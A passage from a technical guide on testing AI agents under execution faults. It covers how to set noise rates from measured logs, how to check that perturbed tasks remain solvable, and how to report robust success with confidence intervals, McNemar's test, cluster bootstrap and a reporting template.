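A wrong instruction from the agent and a faulty execution lead to the same states and success rate if they are equally probable. The distinction matters when an evaluator decides how much noise to add, because the agent's own mistakes already occur in the clean test. Suppose recordings show that 5% of a phone agent's taps land in the wrong place. If the agent chose the wrong coordinates for 4% and the phone misplaced the other 1%, the evaluator should add only the 1%, because adding all 5% would count the agent's mistakes twice.

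Yu and colleagues also consider a world that can react to an action in several ways, with no known probabilities. Their method treats the agent's slips as random and the world's reactions as worst-case, and finds the plan with the highest guaranteed probability of success. An evaluator who has good data on one source of error and none on another could likewise treat the first as random and the second as worst-case.

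### Basing the rate on measurements

Benchmark designers seem to choose most fault rates rather than measure them. Cui and colleagues say they do not claim that their mildest levels match the drift of real robots. Machado and colleagues designed sticky actions to defeat memorisation, not to match how often joysticks fail. *Luck Is Not Skill* fixed its mixture of tool faults before registering its hypotheses. This prevented its results from influencing the mixture, but it does not make the mixture typical of any real service.

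Wang and colleagues come closest to basing their noise on measurements. They annotated and counted problems in a large collection of logs from real interactions, then kept those that were both common and harmful. The types of fault in the test come from these logs, but the team then tuned the noise to do damage, so its effect can't be taken as the effect of the faults in the logs.

An evaluator with access to a working system can build a better perturbation model by measuring the system's errors. For a robot arm, this means recording each command and the movement that followed. Even a healthy arm lags behind its commands, so the useful measurement is the difference from the arm's normal response, sorted by joint, speed, load and direction. Replaying the recorded errors in their original order also preserves patterns over time, such as a loose joint slipping whenever it reverses.

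For software tools, the service's logs show how often calls fail. The evaluator should count first attempts separately from automatic retries and record how long each fault lasts. The evaluator also has to compare the error log with the database to find writes that took effect but were reported as timed out.

For phone agents, the equivalent is to compare the taps the agent sent with those the app received. An average can also mislead here. Coati's developers found an app that dropped longer presses just after it opened, so its faults would all occur at the start of an episode.

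Some agents give advice that people carry out. In their paper on uncertain execution, Liu and colleagues mention patients who refuse a drug, forget it or take too much. A single rate of "non-compliance" would not be enough to model these different disturbances, because forgetting resembles a dropped command, while an overdose resembles a command that is too strong.

Measured rates are often too low to test directly. Suppose a log shows 300 failures in 60,000 first calls, or 0.5%. Only 4.9% of ten-call episodes would then contain a fault, and an evaluator would need thousands of episodes to see how the agent handles them. It is cheaper to run one set of episodes with no faults and another with exactly one fault, placed on a randomly chosen call, and then weight the results by how often each occurs. If the agent solves 90% of episodes without a fault and 60% with one, its expected success rate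 is

0.951 × 90% + 0.048 × 60% ≈ 88.5%.

The drop is 1.5 points. Episodes with two or more faults barely affect this result because they make up only about 0.1% of episodes. A test with faults on 25% of calls would produce a much larger drop. We would learn little about this service from such a test, though it might still help find weaknesses.

### Checking that the task is still possible

A low score under noise shows fragility only if the disturbed task is still solvable. Cui and colleagues checked this in LIBERO-RIG with controllers that correct for a known fault. When the arm rotated every command, for example, they replayed human demonstrations with each command rotated back by the same angle. Even at 25 degrees, these replays succeeded 93% to 107% as often as replays without the fault. There were only 20 replays per suite, so the excess over 100% is chance. OpenVLA-OFT solved 14.5%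 of episodes at that angle. Since the arm can still do the task, the model fails because it is not given the rotation and does not infer it.

A failed solvability check does not prove that a task is impossible. When Cui and colleagues changed the control rate and replayed demonstrations with adjusted timing, even mild changes seemed to make the tasks unsolvable. They concluded that the test was at fault, because a fixed replay cannot correct errors as it runs, and replaced it with a closed-loop controller that reads the arm's true position at every step.

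That controller also failed to confirm 30 groups of episodes, including some with a moved robot base or a raised table. The team at first excluded these groups from the scores. A later audit found that at least one model did reasonably well in 29 of them, and that in 17 some model solved over 85% of episodes. The remaining group had 20 successes across four models. Excluding the groups raised the scores, especially those of the weaker models, and reversed the ranking of π0 and π0.5 on changes in table height. The final benchmark therefore includes all the groups, and the team publishes the checks separately.

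The software also needs checking. An early version of the test converted X-VLA's absolute commands into increments, and the model's clean success fell to between 1% and 57%, depending on the suite. Because the team ran a clean test first, they recognised the drop as their own integration error and discarded the results.

The definition of success needs the same care. Wang and colleagues propose a strict score that counts an episode as solved only if the result is right and a judging model detects no invalid step. This removes lucky successes. But it also fails an agent that makes one mistake because of the noise, notices it and recovers completely, so the score is a poor measure of recovery.

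### The best achievable score

Even a solvable task may be impossible to solve every time. The lane agent's 34.9% against the adversary is the best possible score, because any agent needs at least ten successful moves to reach the goal, and each move has a 10% chance of giving the adversary control. Its 58.2% with random slips is far from the best possible, because the agent that presses against the wall always reaches the goal if there is no time limit. Without a reference score, a reader would probably think the 58.2% was the better result.

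For small problems, Liu and colleagues' equation gives the exact reference score if the agent picks the highest-Q action in every state. For larger problems, the evaluator can take the reference score from people, a controller that knows the fault, or the best result of any agent. These scores are achievable, but a better agent may exceed them. The best model outscored LIBERO-RIG's controller on 28 of the 30 groups that the controller could not confirm.

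### Several severity levels

Designers are not good at guessing how severe a disturbance will be. Cui and colleagues predicted in writing that a wrong control rate would do little harm, but it was the most damaging fault at level 4. Testing at several levels protects against such misjudgements, because at a single level every agent may pass or every agent may fail.

Testing at several levels also shows how much disturbance each agent can tolerate. If the required success rate is 80%, π0.5 tolerates rotations of up to 10 degrees, OpenVLA-OFT up to 5, and X-VLA at least 25, the largest rotation tested. An engineer whose calibration may be off by 8 degrees can use these figures directly, but would find an average over all five levels much less helpful.

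### Planning for the wrong slip rate

An agent that plans ahead has to assume some noise rate, and the actual rate may be different. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, tested this on Frozen Lake. Their planners simulate many possible games before each move. The standard planner trusts its simulator, while the robust planners assume the worst outcome probabilities within a set distance of the simulator's. These are the success rates over 100 runs, with the robust planner that did best in most conditions:

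| Assumed slip rate | Planner | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Standard | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.3 | Robust | 58% | 32% | 20% |
| 0.4 | Standard | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.4 | Robust | 38% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.5 | Standard | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| 0.5 | Robust | 28% | 18% | 10% |

When the actual slip rate was 0.1, assuming 0.5 instead of 0.3 cut the robust planner's success from 58% to 28%. But assuming the correct rate did not give the best results. When the actual rate was 0.5, the robust planner succeeded twice as often if it assumed 0.3 as if it assumed 0.5. This may be because most simulated games end in a hole at high slip rates, so the planner learns little from them. The robust planner also did much better than the standard one when the assumed rate was correct, so it does more than protect against a wrong assumption.

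A betting game, which Dam and colleagues also used, shows more clearly how a mismatch can reduce success. Suppose a gambler has £5 and wants £10. With a single £5 bet, the chance of reaching £10 is the chance of winning that bet. With repeated £1 bets, it is 88.4% if each bet wins 60% of the time, but only 11.6% if each wins 40% of the time. A planner that assumes a 60% win rate should therefore make £1 bets, but if the true rate is 40%, it will succeed 11.6% of the time instead of the 40% it would get from a single bet.

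Dam and colleagues also found that their standard planner failed badly when it overestimated its chances. They attribute this failure to large single bets, and the robust planners' better results to smaller ones. That explanation is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic, at least for a gambler who starts halfway to the target.

### Whether to adopt one standard setting

If every paper used the same noise, readers could compare scores directly. Atari papers differ in whether they use sticky actions, so a score means little unless the reader knows which setting was used. A standard also prevents researchers from picking the noise level at which their own agent looks best.

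The drawback of a standard perturbation model is that developers can train for it. OFT-Plus beats OpenVLA-OFT only on the kinds of camera changes it trained on, and Cui and colleagues point out that a benchmark with only camera changes would make OFT-Plus look robust. They publish the exact disturbance for each episode of their own benchmark so that others can repeat the test, but developers could also train on those disturbances.

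*Luck Is Not Skill* partly addresses this problem by using two of its fault types only for testing, not for training. A standard benchmark could likewise keep some disturbances secret and replace them from time to time, though this would make old and new scores harder to compare.

No standard will fit every use. LIBERO-RIG, for example, leaves out delayed commands, which may be the fault that matters most on a conveyor belt. A public standard is useful for comparing research papers, but when choosing an agent for a particular job, a test that reproduces that job's faults at their measured rates is better evidence, even if nobody else can compare their scores with the results.

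## Reporting robust success with confidence intervals

An evaluator who has chosen a perturbation model still has to decide how many episodes to run and how much to conclude from them. Suppose a tool-using agent attempts 100 different tasks, once cleanly and once with a fault on 10% of its calls. These are the (invented) results:

| | Solved with noise | Failed with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
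| **Solved cleanly** | 68 | 27 | 95 |
| **Failed cleanly** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Clean success is 95% and robust success is 70%, a drop of 25 points. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would give somewhat different figures, and confidence intervals show roughly how much they would vary.

### Clean and robust success

The *Wilson interval* is a good default for a success rate. Its two ends are

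[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of episodes, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For the invented data, the interval is 88.8% to 97.8% for clean success and 60.4% to 78.1% for robust success. The clean interval reaches further below 95% than above it, because a true rate can't exceed 100%.

Adding episodes narrows a confidence interval slowly. Halving its width takes about four times as many episodes, and even with 400 episodes, a 70% success rate would have an interval of about 65% to 74%.

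### The drop and McNemar's test

To find the interval for the drop, score each pair of episodes 1 if noise turned a success into a failure, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if the result stayed the same. The average score is the drop, D. If b pairs are losses and c pairs are gains, its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is

√[((b + c)/n − D²)/n] = √[(0.29 − 0.0625)/100] = 4.8 points.

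The 95% interval is D plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 15.7 to 34.3 points.

If the clean and noisy episodes had used different tasks, the interval would have been 15.1 to 34.9 points, so pairing helps only slightly here. Almost every task succeeded without noise, so the clean results are little help in predicting which tasks will fail with it. Pairing usually helps more when tasks vary widely in difficulty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example where two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 and pairing reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third.

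*McNemar's test* checks whether the drop could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 71 pairs with the same result both times. If noise made no difference to the overall success rate, each of the other 29 pairs would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, give the exact p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven:

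p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summed over i = 0 to the smaller of b and c.

With 27 losses and 2 gains, p is about 0.0000016.

Comparing the separate intervals by eye is a poor substitute for this test. Suppose another agent solves 80 of 100 tasks cleanly and 70 with noise. Its Wilson intervals overlap, at 71.1% to 86.7% and 60.4% to 78.1%. The strength of the evidence for a real drop depends on how many tasks the agent lost and gained under noise, which these totals don't show. If it lost ten and gained none, p is 0.002, which is strong evidence of a real drop. If it lost 25 and gained 15, p is about 0.15, and chance is a plausible explanation.

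A large p-value doesn't show that an agent is robust. With only 20 pairs, of which three are losses and one is a gain, p is 0.63, but the confidence interval for the drop in success runs from about −9 to 29 points. To claim robustness, an evaluator should choose the largest acceptable drop in advance and show that the whole interval lies below it. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses this approach to find how few messages a robot team needs. It accepts a scheme with fewer messages only if a lower confidence bound shows that its success rate is at most five points below that of full communication.

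### Retention ratio and conditional retention

The retention ratio is 70/95, or 73.7%. Dividing the ends of the two Wilson intervals by each other would give a range that is too wide, 62% to 88%. It is better to take logarithms, which turn the ratio into a difference:

ln(R/C) ± 1.96√[(b + c)/(R × C)],

where R and C are the numbers of episodes solved with noise and cleanly. Converting back from logarithms gives 64.7% to 83.9%.

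This is an example of the *delta method*, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near the estimate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the method for scores that aren't simple averages, but warns that it is unreliable in small samples. It also fails if the agent solves no tasks under noise, because zero has no logarithm.

Conditional retention is a proportion, 68 of 95, or 71.6%, so the Wilson formula applies with n = 95 and gives an interval of 61.8% to 79.7%. This interval does not account for how those 95 tasks were selected, which needs a separate check.

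### Small samples and rates near 0% or 100%

Many papers use a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the *central limit theorem*, which implies that an average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. It also estimates the uncertainty from the observed success rate. If an agent solves five tasks out of five, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, even though five successes don't prove that the agent never fails.

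Three other methods avoid this problem:

- The Wilson interval still uses a normal approximation, but calculates the uncertainty separately for each possible true rate. A true rate of 80% could easily produce five successes out of five, so the interval includes it.
- The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. It leaves out a true rate only if results at least as high, or at least as low, as the observed one would have a probability below 2.5%. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but it is usually wider than necessary.
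- A *Bayesian interval* starts from an assumption about which rates are plausible. If all rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible at first, then after s successes and f failures the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

These are the intervals for three results, in percent:

| Result | Normal formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
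|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 17.1 to 102.9 | 23.1 to 88.2 | 14.7 to 94.7 | 22.3 to 88.2 |
| 5 of 5 | 100 to 100 | 56.6 to 100 | 47.8 to 100 | 54.1 to 99.6 |
| 95 of 100 | 90.7 to 99.3 | 88.8 to 97.8 | 88.7 to 98.4 | 88.8 to 97.8 |

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even in much smaller tests. The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, as that method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal formula.

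*Alpha* (Joy, 2026) shows how little five runs can establish. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a block and place it in a target zone, following a plan from either the language model Llama-3 or a fixed script. In one condition, the grip could slip when the arm lifted the block. Each planner succeeded in three of five runs at the mildest setting, two at the middle setting and one at the strongest. The Wilson interval is 23.1% to 88.2% for three successes and 3.6% to 62.4% for one, so the steady decline could be chance. Joy therefore treats the trends across settings as descriptive.

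Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies on physical robots report results from only about 20 to 40 trials. Their method adds many simulated trials and uses paired real and simulated trials to correct for the simulator's errors. In their experiments it needed 20% to 25% fewer physical trials, but it doesn't help when the simulator is too unlike the real robot.

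Even if an agent never fails in a set of independent runs, the evaluator can put an upper limit on its failure rate. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of completing 59 runs without a failure. So 59 runs without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. If one run fails, the evaluator needs 93 runs in total to reach the same conclusion. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 runs without a failure.

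### Certifying an agent over a grid of noise levels

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses upper limits like these to decide whether to accept a control policy from an outside supplier. The evaluator can see only which action the policy chooses for each observation. An episode counts as a failure if the agent misses its goal or breaks its safety limits too often. Without the safety condition, an episode in which a car drove through every hazard to reach its goal would count as a success.

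They tested four policies in each of three simulated environments. One test added random errors to the commands and observations, with three error sizes for each, including zero, for nine combinations. For each combination, they ran 10,000 episodes and calculated a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate. A policy passes only if this bound is at most 5%.

Any of the nine bounds could be wrong. GS and colleagues want a 90% probability that all nine hold, so they use a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowed 10% error equally and gives each bound a 1.1% chance of being too low.

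The correction can decide whether a policy passes. In the car environment, one policy failed 4.60% of its clean episodes, but GS and colleagues rejected it because its corrected bound was 5.10%, above the 5% limit. At 90% confidence without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed. The rejection means that 10,000 episodes were not enough to prove the failure rate was below 5%. The true rate is probably below 5%, and about 15,000 episodes would probably have been enough to prove it.

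The grid also separates execution noise from observation noise, since a single "noise" score would hide differences between their effects. Another policy in the car environment failed 19.52% of clean episodes, 20.37% of episodes with the larger command errors, and 74.50% of episodes with the smaller observation errors.

The certificates apply only to the nine tested combinations and give no guarantee for the noise levels in between. They also apply to one trained policy, not to the method that produced it, because GS and colleagues trained each policy only once. A second training run could produce a better or worse policy.

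GS and colleagues also calculate lower bounds for average reward, but these are too loose to be useful. One policy had an average reward of 26.45 and a lower bound of −273.54. Their method for rewards assumes only that rewards lie within a fixed range, which, judging from these figures, is about 20,000 points wide.

### Repeated runs of the same task

All of these formulas for success rates treat the runs as independent. Runs of the same task usually aren't, since an agent that finds a task hard once will probably find it hard again. If each task has m runs and the correlation between them is ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

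n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 40 tasks, five seeds each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs are worth 200/3, or about 67. At a success rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 11 points, while the usual formula would give 6.

Running more seeds per task soon adds little information. With this correlation, 40 tasks never provide more information than 80 independent runs, no matter how many seeds the evaluator adds, whereas 200 different tasks with one run each provide as much as 200 independent runs.

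One way to allow for this is to resample whole tasks, known as a *cluster bootstrap*:

1. Draw 40 tasks at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include every clean and noisy run of each task drawn.
3. Calculate the drop, the retention ratio or any other measure from these runs.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

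Gan, Cai and colleagues found that resampling by task can overturn a conclusion. They tested whether further training improved a web agent, using 11 tasks with 25 seeds each. One trained version beat the original with p = 0.001 when they treated all the episodes as independent, but the evidence was no longer convincing once they grouped the episodes by task. When they repeated that version's training with six different seeds, its average success was about the same as the original agent's, so the first run's improvement had been luck.

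In LIBERO-RIG, each suite's 500 episodes come from only ten tasks. If the correlation within tasks were 0.2, the 500 episodes would provide only as much information as about 46 independent ones, and the margin of error at 70% success would be 13 percentage points instead of 4. The episodes still measure success on those ten tasks precisely, and they support comparisons between models on them because every model attempts the same ten, but they are much weaker evidence about other household tasks.

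Resampling ten tasks tends to give intervals that are too narrow, because ten tasks show too little of the variation among all possible tasks. A table of results for each task is more informative.

In the extreme case, runs are identical. One of Alpha's faults shifted the arm's target out of reach. At each setting, all five of a planner's runs left the block exactly the same distance from the goal, because nothing varied between them. Joy reports zero successes out of five, with an interval of 0% to 43.4%, but five identical runs provide only as much evidence as one. The Wilson interval for a single failure is 0% to 79.3%.

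### Miller and Bowyer on normal approximations

Miller recommends the normal formula, with a corrected standard error when questions come in groups:

SE = (1/n)√[Σ (sum of (s − s̄) within a group)²], summed over the groups,

where s is the score on one question and s̄ is the average over all n questions. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, this standard error was about three times the usual one. In a mathematics test that asked each question in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for large tests unless the sampling method or the score is complicated.

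Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for tests with thousands of questions but object to it for tests with fewer than a few hundred, where its intervals are usually too narrow. They found that Miller's correction for groups doesn't solve the problem. In their simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. They argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough for the normal formula, so it is simpler to use methods that work at any sample size.

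Most of the robustness tests discussed so far have between 20 and a few hundred tasks, so Bowyer and colleagues' warning applies to them. But ignoring groups of correlated runs can distort an interval more than choosing the wrong formula. For 95 successes out of 100, the normal and Wilson intervals differ by at most two percentage points at either end, while accounting for correlation among five runs per task can make an interval almost twice as wide. An evaluator should first count the independent tasks and then choose a formula suited to that number.

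### The clean rerun

Conditional retention includes only tasks that the agent solved in the clean run, and some of those successes were lucky. Suppose an agent solves half the tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. On average, it solves 60% of the tasks in one clean run and (0.9² + 0.3²)/2, or 45%, in both of two clean runs. So 45/60, or 75%, of its successes in the first run recur in the second. If the second run included a disturbance that had no effect, conditional retention would still be 75%.

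The remedy is to run every task a second time without noise, from the same start but with new random draws for the agent. The share of first-run successes that the agent repeats is the baseline for conditional retention. In the invented data, suppose the agent solves 91 of the 95 tasks again, or 95.8%. Conditional retention under noise was 71.6%, so noise accounts for about 24 percentage points of the loss.

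The drop and the retention ratio don't have this bias, since they include every task whatever happened in the first run.

Without a rerun, an evaluator can still estimate the largest share of successes that might fail to recur by chance. If the runs of each task are independent, the expected share that recur is at least the clean success rate. An agent with 95% clean success should therefore repeat at least 95% of its successes, but one with 40% might repeat as few as 40%. In SWE-Residual, conditional retention on DeepSWE was well below each agent's clean success rate, so the loss was larger than chance variation between clean runs would be expected to cause.

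### The worst of many disturbances

A similar bias affects the score for whichever disturbance looks most harmful in a long list. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 70% under each of 20 disturbances, and each test has 100 episodes. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 61% on average, just by chance. If a paper named that disturbance as the agent's main weakness, a second test would probably give a higher score. Likewise, the best-scoring of many trained agents usually looks better than it is, and Gan, Cai and colleagues warn that using the best version as the headline result biases that result upwards.

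To avoid this bias, the evaluator can use one set of episodes to find the worst disturbance and a fresh set to measure its effect. The study of robot messages, for example, searched thousands of combinations of message rules and sending rates, fixed a short list before seeing any final results, and tested the list on 3,000 new scenarios per condition.

Testing many disturbances also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests of disturbances that have no effect, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 can be as high as 64%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and widens the confidence intervals. Corrected for 20 tests, the interval for 70 successes out of 100 becomes 55.0% to 81.7%.

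The correction for multiple comparisons remains valid when the tests are related, as they are when every disturbance is compared with the same set of clean episodes. But if the agent was lucky in those clean episodes, every drop in success will look too large, and no such correction will fix that. The evaluator should therefore run more episodes for the shared clean test than for each disturbance.

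### Matching seeds and starting conditions

Using the same random seeds in two tests makes the comparison fairer and often more precise. In Alpha, the two planners ran on the same seeds, and the block slipped from the grip in the same episodes for both. With one type of fault excluded, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 episodes.

Each planner produced its whole plan at the start and could not respond to a dropped block, so Joy goes too far in concluding that Llama-3 showed no reasoning deficit under these disturbances. The results show that the two plans worked equally well, but give no evidence about which planner would recover better if it could observe the scene again.

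The scripted planner's overall lead, 48 successes to 33 out of 75, comes entirely from the excluded fault. McNemar's test gives p = 0.0003, but the comparison is unfair because that fault corrupts the text of the language model's plan, and the scripted planner doesn't produce any text. The fault should have occurred only 46% of the time at its lowest setting and 73% at the middle one. Llama-3 failed all 15 runs with this fault, which would happen in only about one in 230 experiments if the fault occurred independently at those rates, so the software may not have applied it as described.

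Fixing the random seed doesn't control everything in a test on a physical robot. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding robot from several fixed starting positions. It succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of these positions, but failed all eight runs from the same four after someone reorganised the laboratory. If the first set of runs had been the clean test and the second the noisy one, the evaluator would have attributed the drop to the noise.

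Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating between policies in a single session, without telling the person who judges success which one is running. An evaluator can alternate clean and noisy episodes in the same way.

### Sample size and stopping rules

An evaluator should decide how many episodes to run before seeing any results. Miller gives a formula for this. For single paired runs of different tasks, it becomes

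n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²,

where δ is the drop to detect and v is the variance of the pair scores, (b + c)/n − D². This gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% level. A 25-point drop like the one in the invented data needs only about 30 pairs. To detect a drop of 5 points when 15% of pairs change, the evaluator needs about 460.

More runs per task can help when an agent's results vary a lot between runs. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

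Checking the results along the way and stopping as soon as they look convincing makes false alarms more likely. If an evaluator tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. The same problem would arise if the car policy with the 5.10% bound were given 5,000 more episodes because the first 10,000 narrowly missed the limit. The policy would have a second chance to pass by luck, and the stated 90% confidence would no longer hold.

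The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of episodes in advance. When every trial is expensive, the evaluator can instead use a *sequential test*, which is designed for repeated checks of the results. Badithela and colleagues point to sequential tests that compare robot policies and remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

### A reporting template

Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask researchers to report the success criteria, the number of runs, their timing and the starting conditions, along with a statistical analysis and a description of the failures. They also ask for counts, not just percentages. In one of their tests, two policies succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 runs, which leaves an 11% probability that the second is actually better. With the same percentages over ten times as many runs, there would be almost no doubt that the first is better.

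The template below adds what a robustness test needs. The example column uses the invented data, with further invented details where necessary.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model, version, surrounding software and any training on the disturbance | Agent X, version 2, no automatic retries, no training with faults |
| Tasks and starts | Number of different tasks, runs per task and how the evaluator chose them | 100 tasks drawn at random from a customer-service log, one pair of runs each |
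| Success and limits | Success check and limit on steps or time, both fixed in advance | Final database matches the expected one within 30 calls |
| Perturbation model | What changes, how often, how strongly, for how long, and what the agent sees | Each call has a 10% chance of failing before it takes effect. The agent sees an error, and a retry has a fresh chance |
| Best achievable score | Evidence that the disturbed tasks are solvable | A script that retries failed calls solved 99 of 100 with the same faults |
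| Pairing | What the clean and noisy runs share, and their order | Same task and starting database, in random order on the same day |
| Stopping rule | Planned number of episodes, and any exclusions | 100 pairs, fixed in advance, none excluded |
| Paired counts | Solved both ways, only cleanly, only with noise, neither way | 68, 27, 2, 3 |
| Clean success | Rate and interval | 95% (88.8% to 97.8%, Wilson) |
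| Robust success | Rate and interval | 70% (60.4% to 78.1%, Wilson) |
| Drop | Difference, interval and test | 25 points (15.7 to 34.3), McNemar p = 0.0000016 |
| Retention ratio | Ratio and interval | 73.7% (64.7% to 83.9%, delta method) |
| Conditional retention | Share and interval, with the clean rerun | 71.6% (61.8% to 79.7%), compared with 95.8% in a clean rerun |
| Repeated tasks | How the intervals allow for several runs per task | Not needed, since each task has one pair |
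| Other comparisons | Number of disturbances tested, and any correction | One disturbance, chosen in advance |
| Failures | Common ways in which noise caused a failure | In 19 of the 27 losses, the agent gave up after one error |
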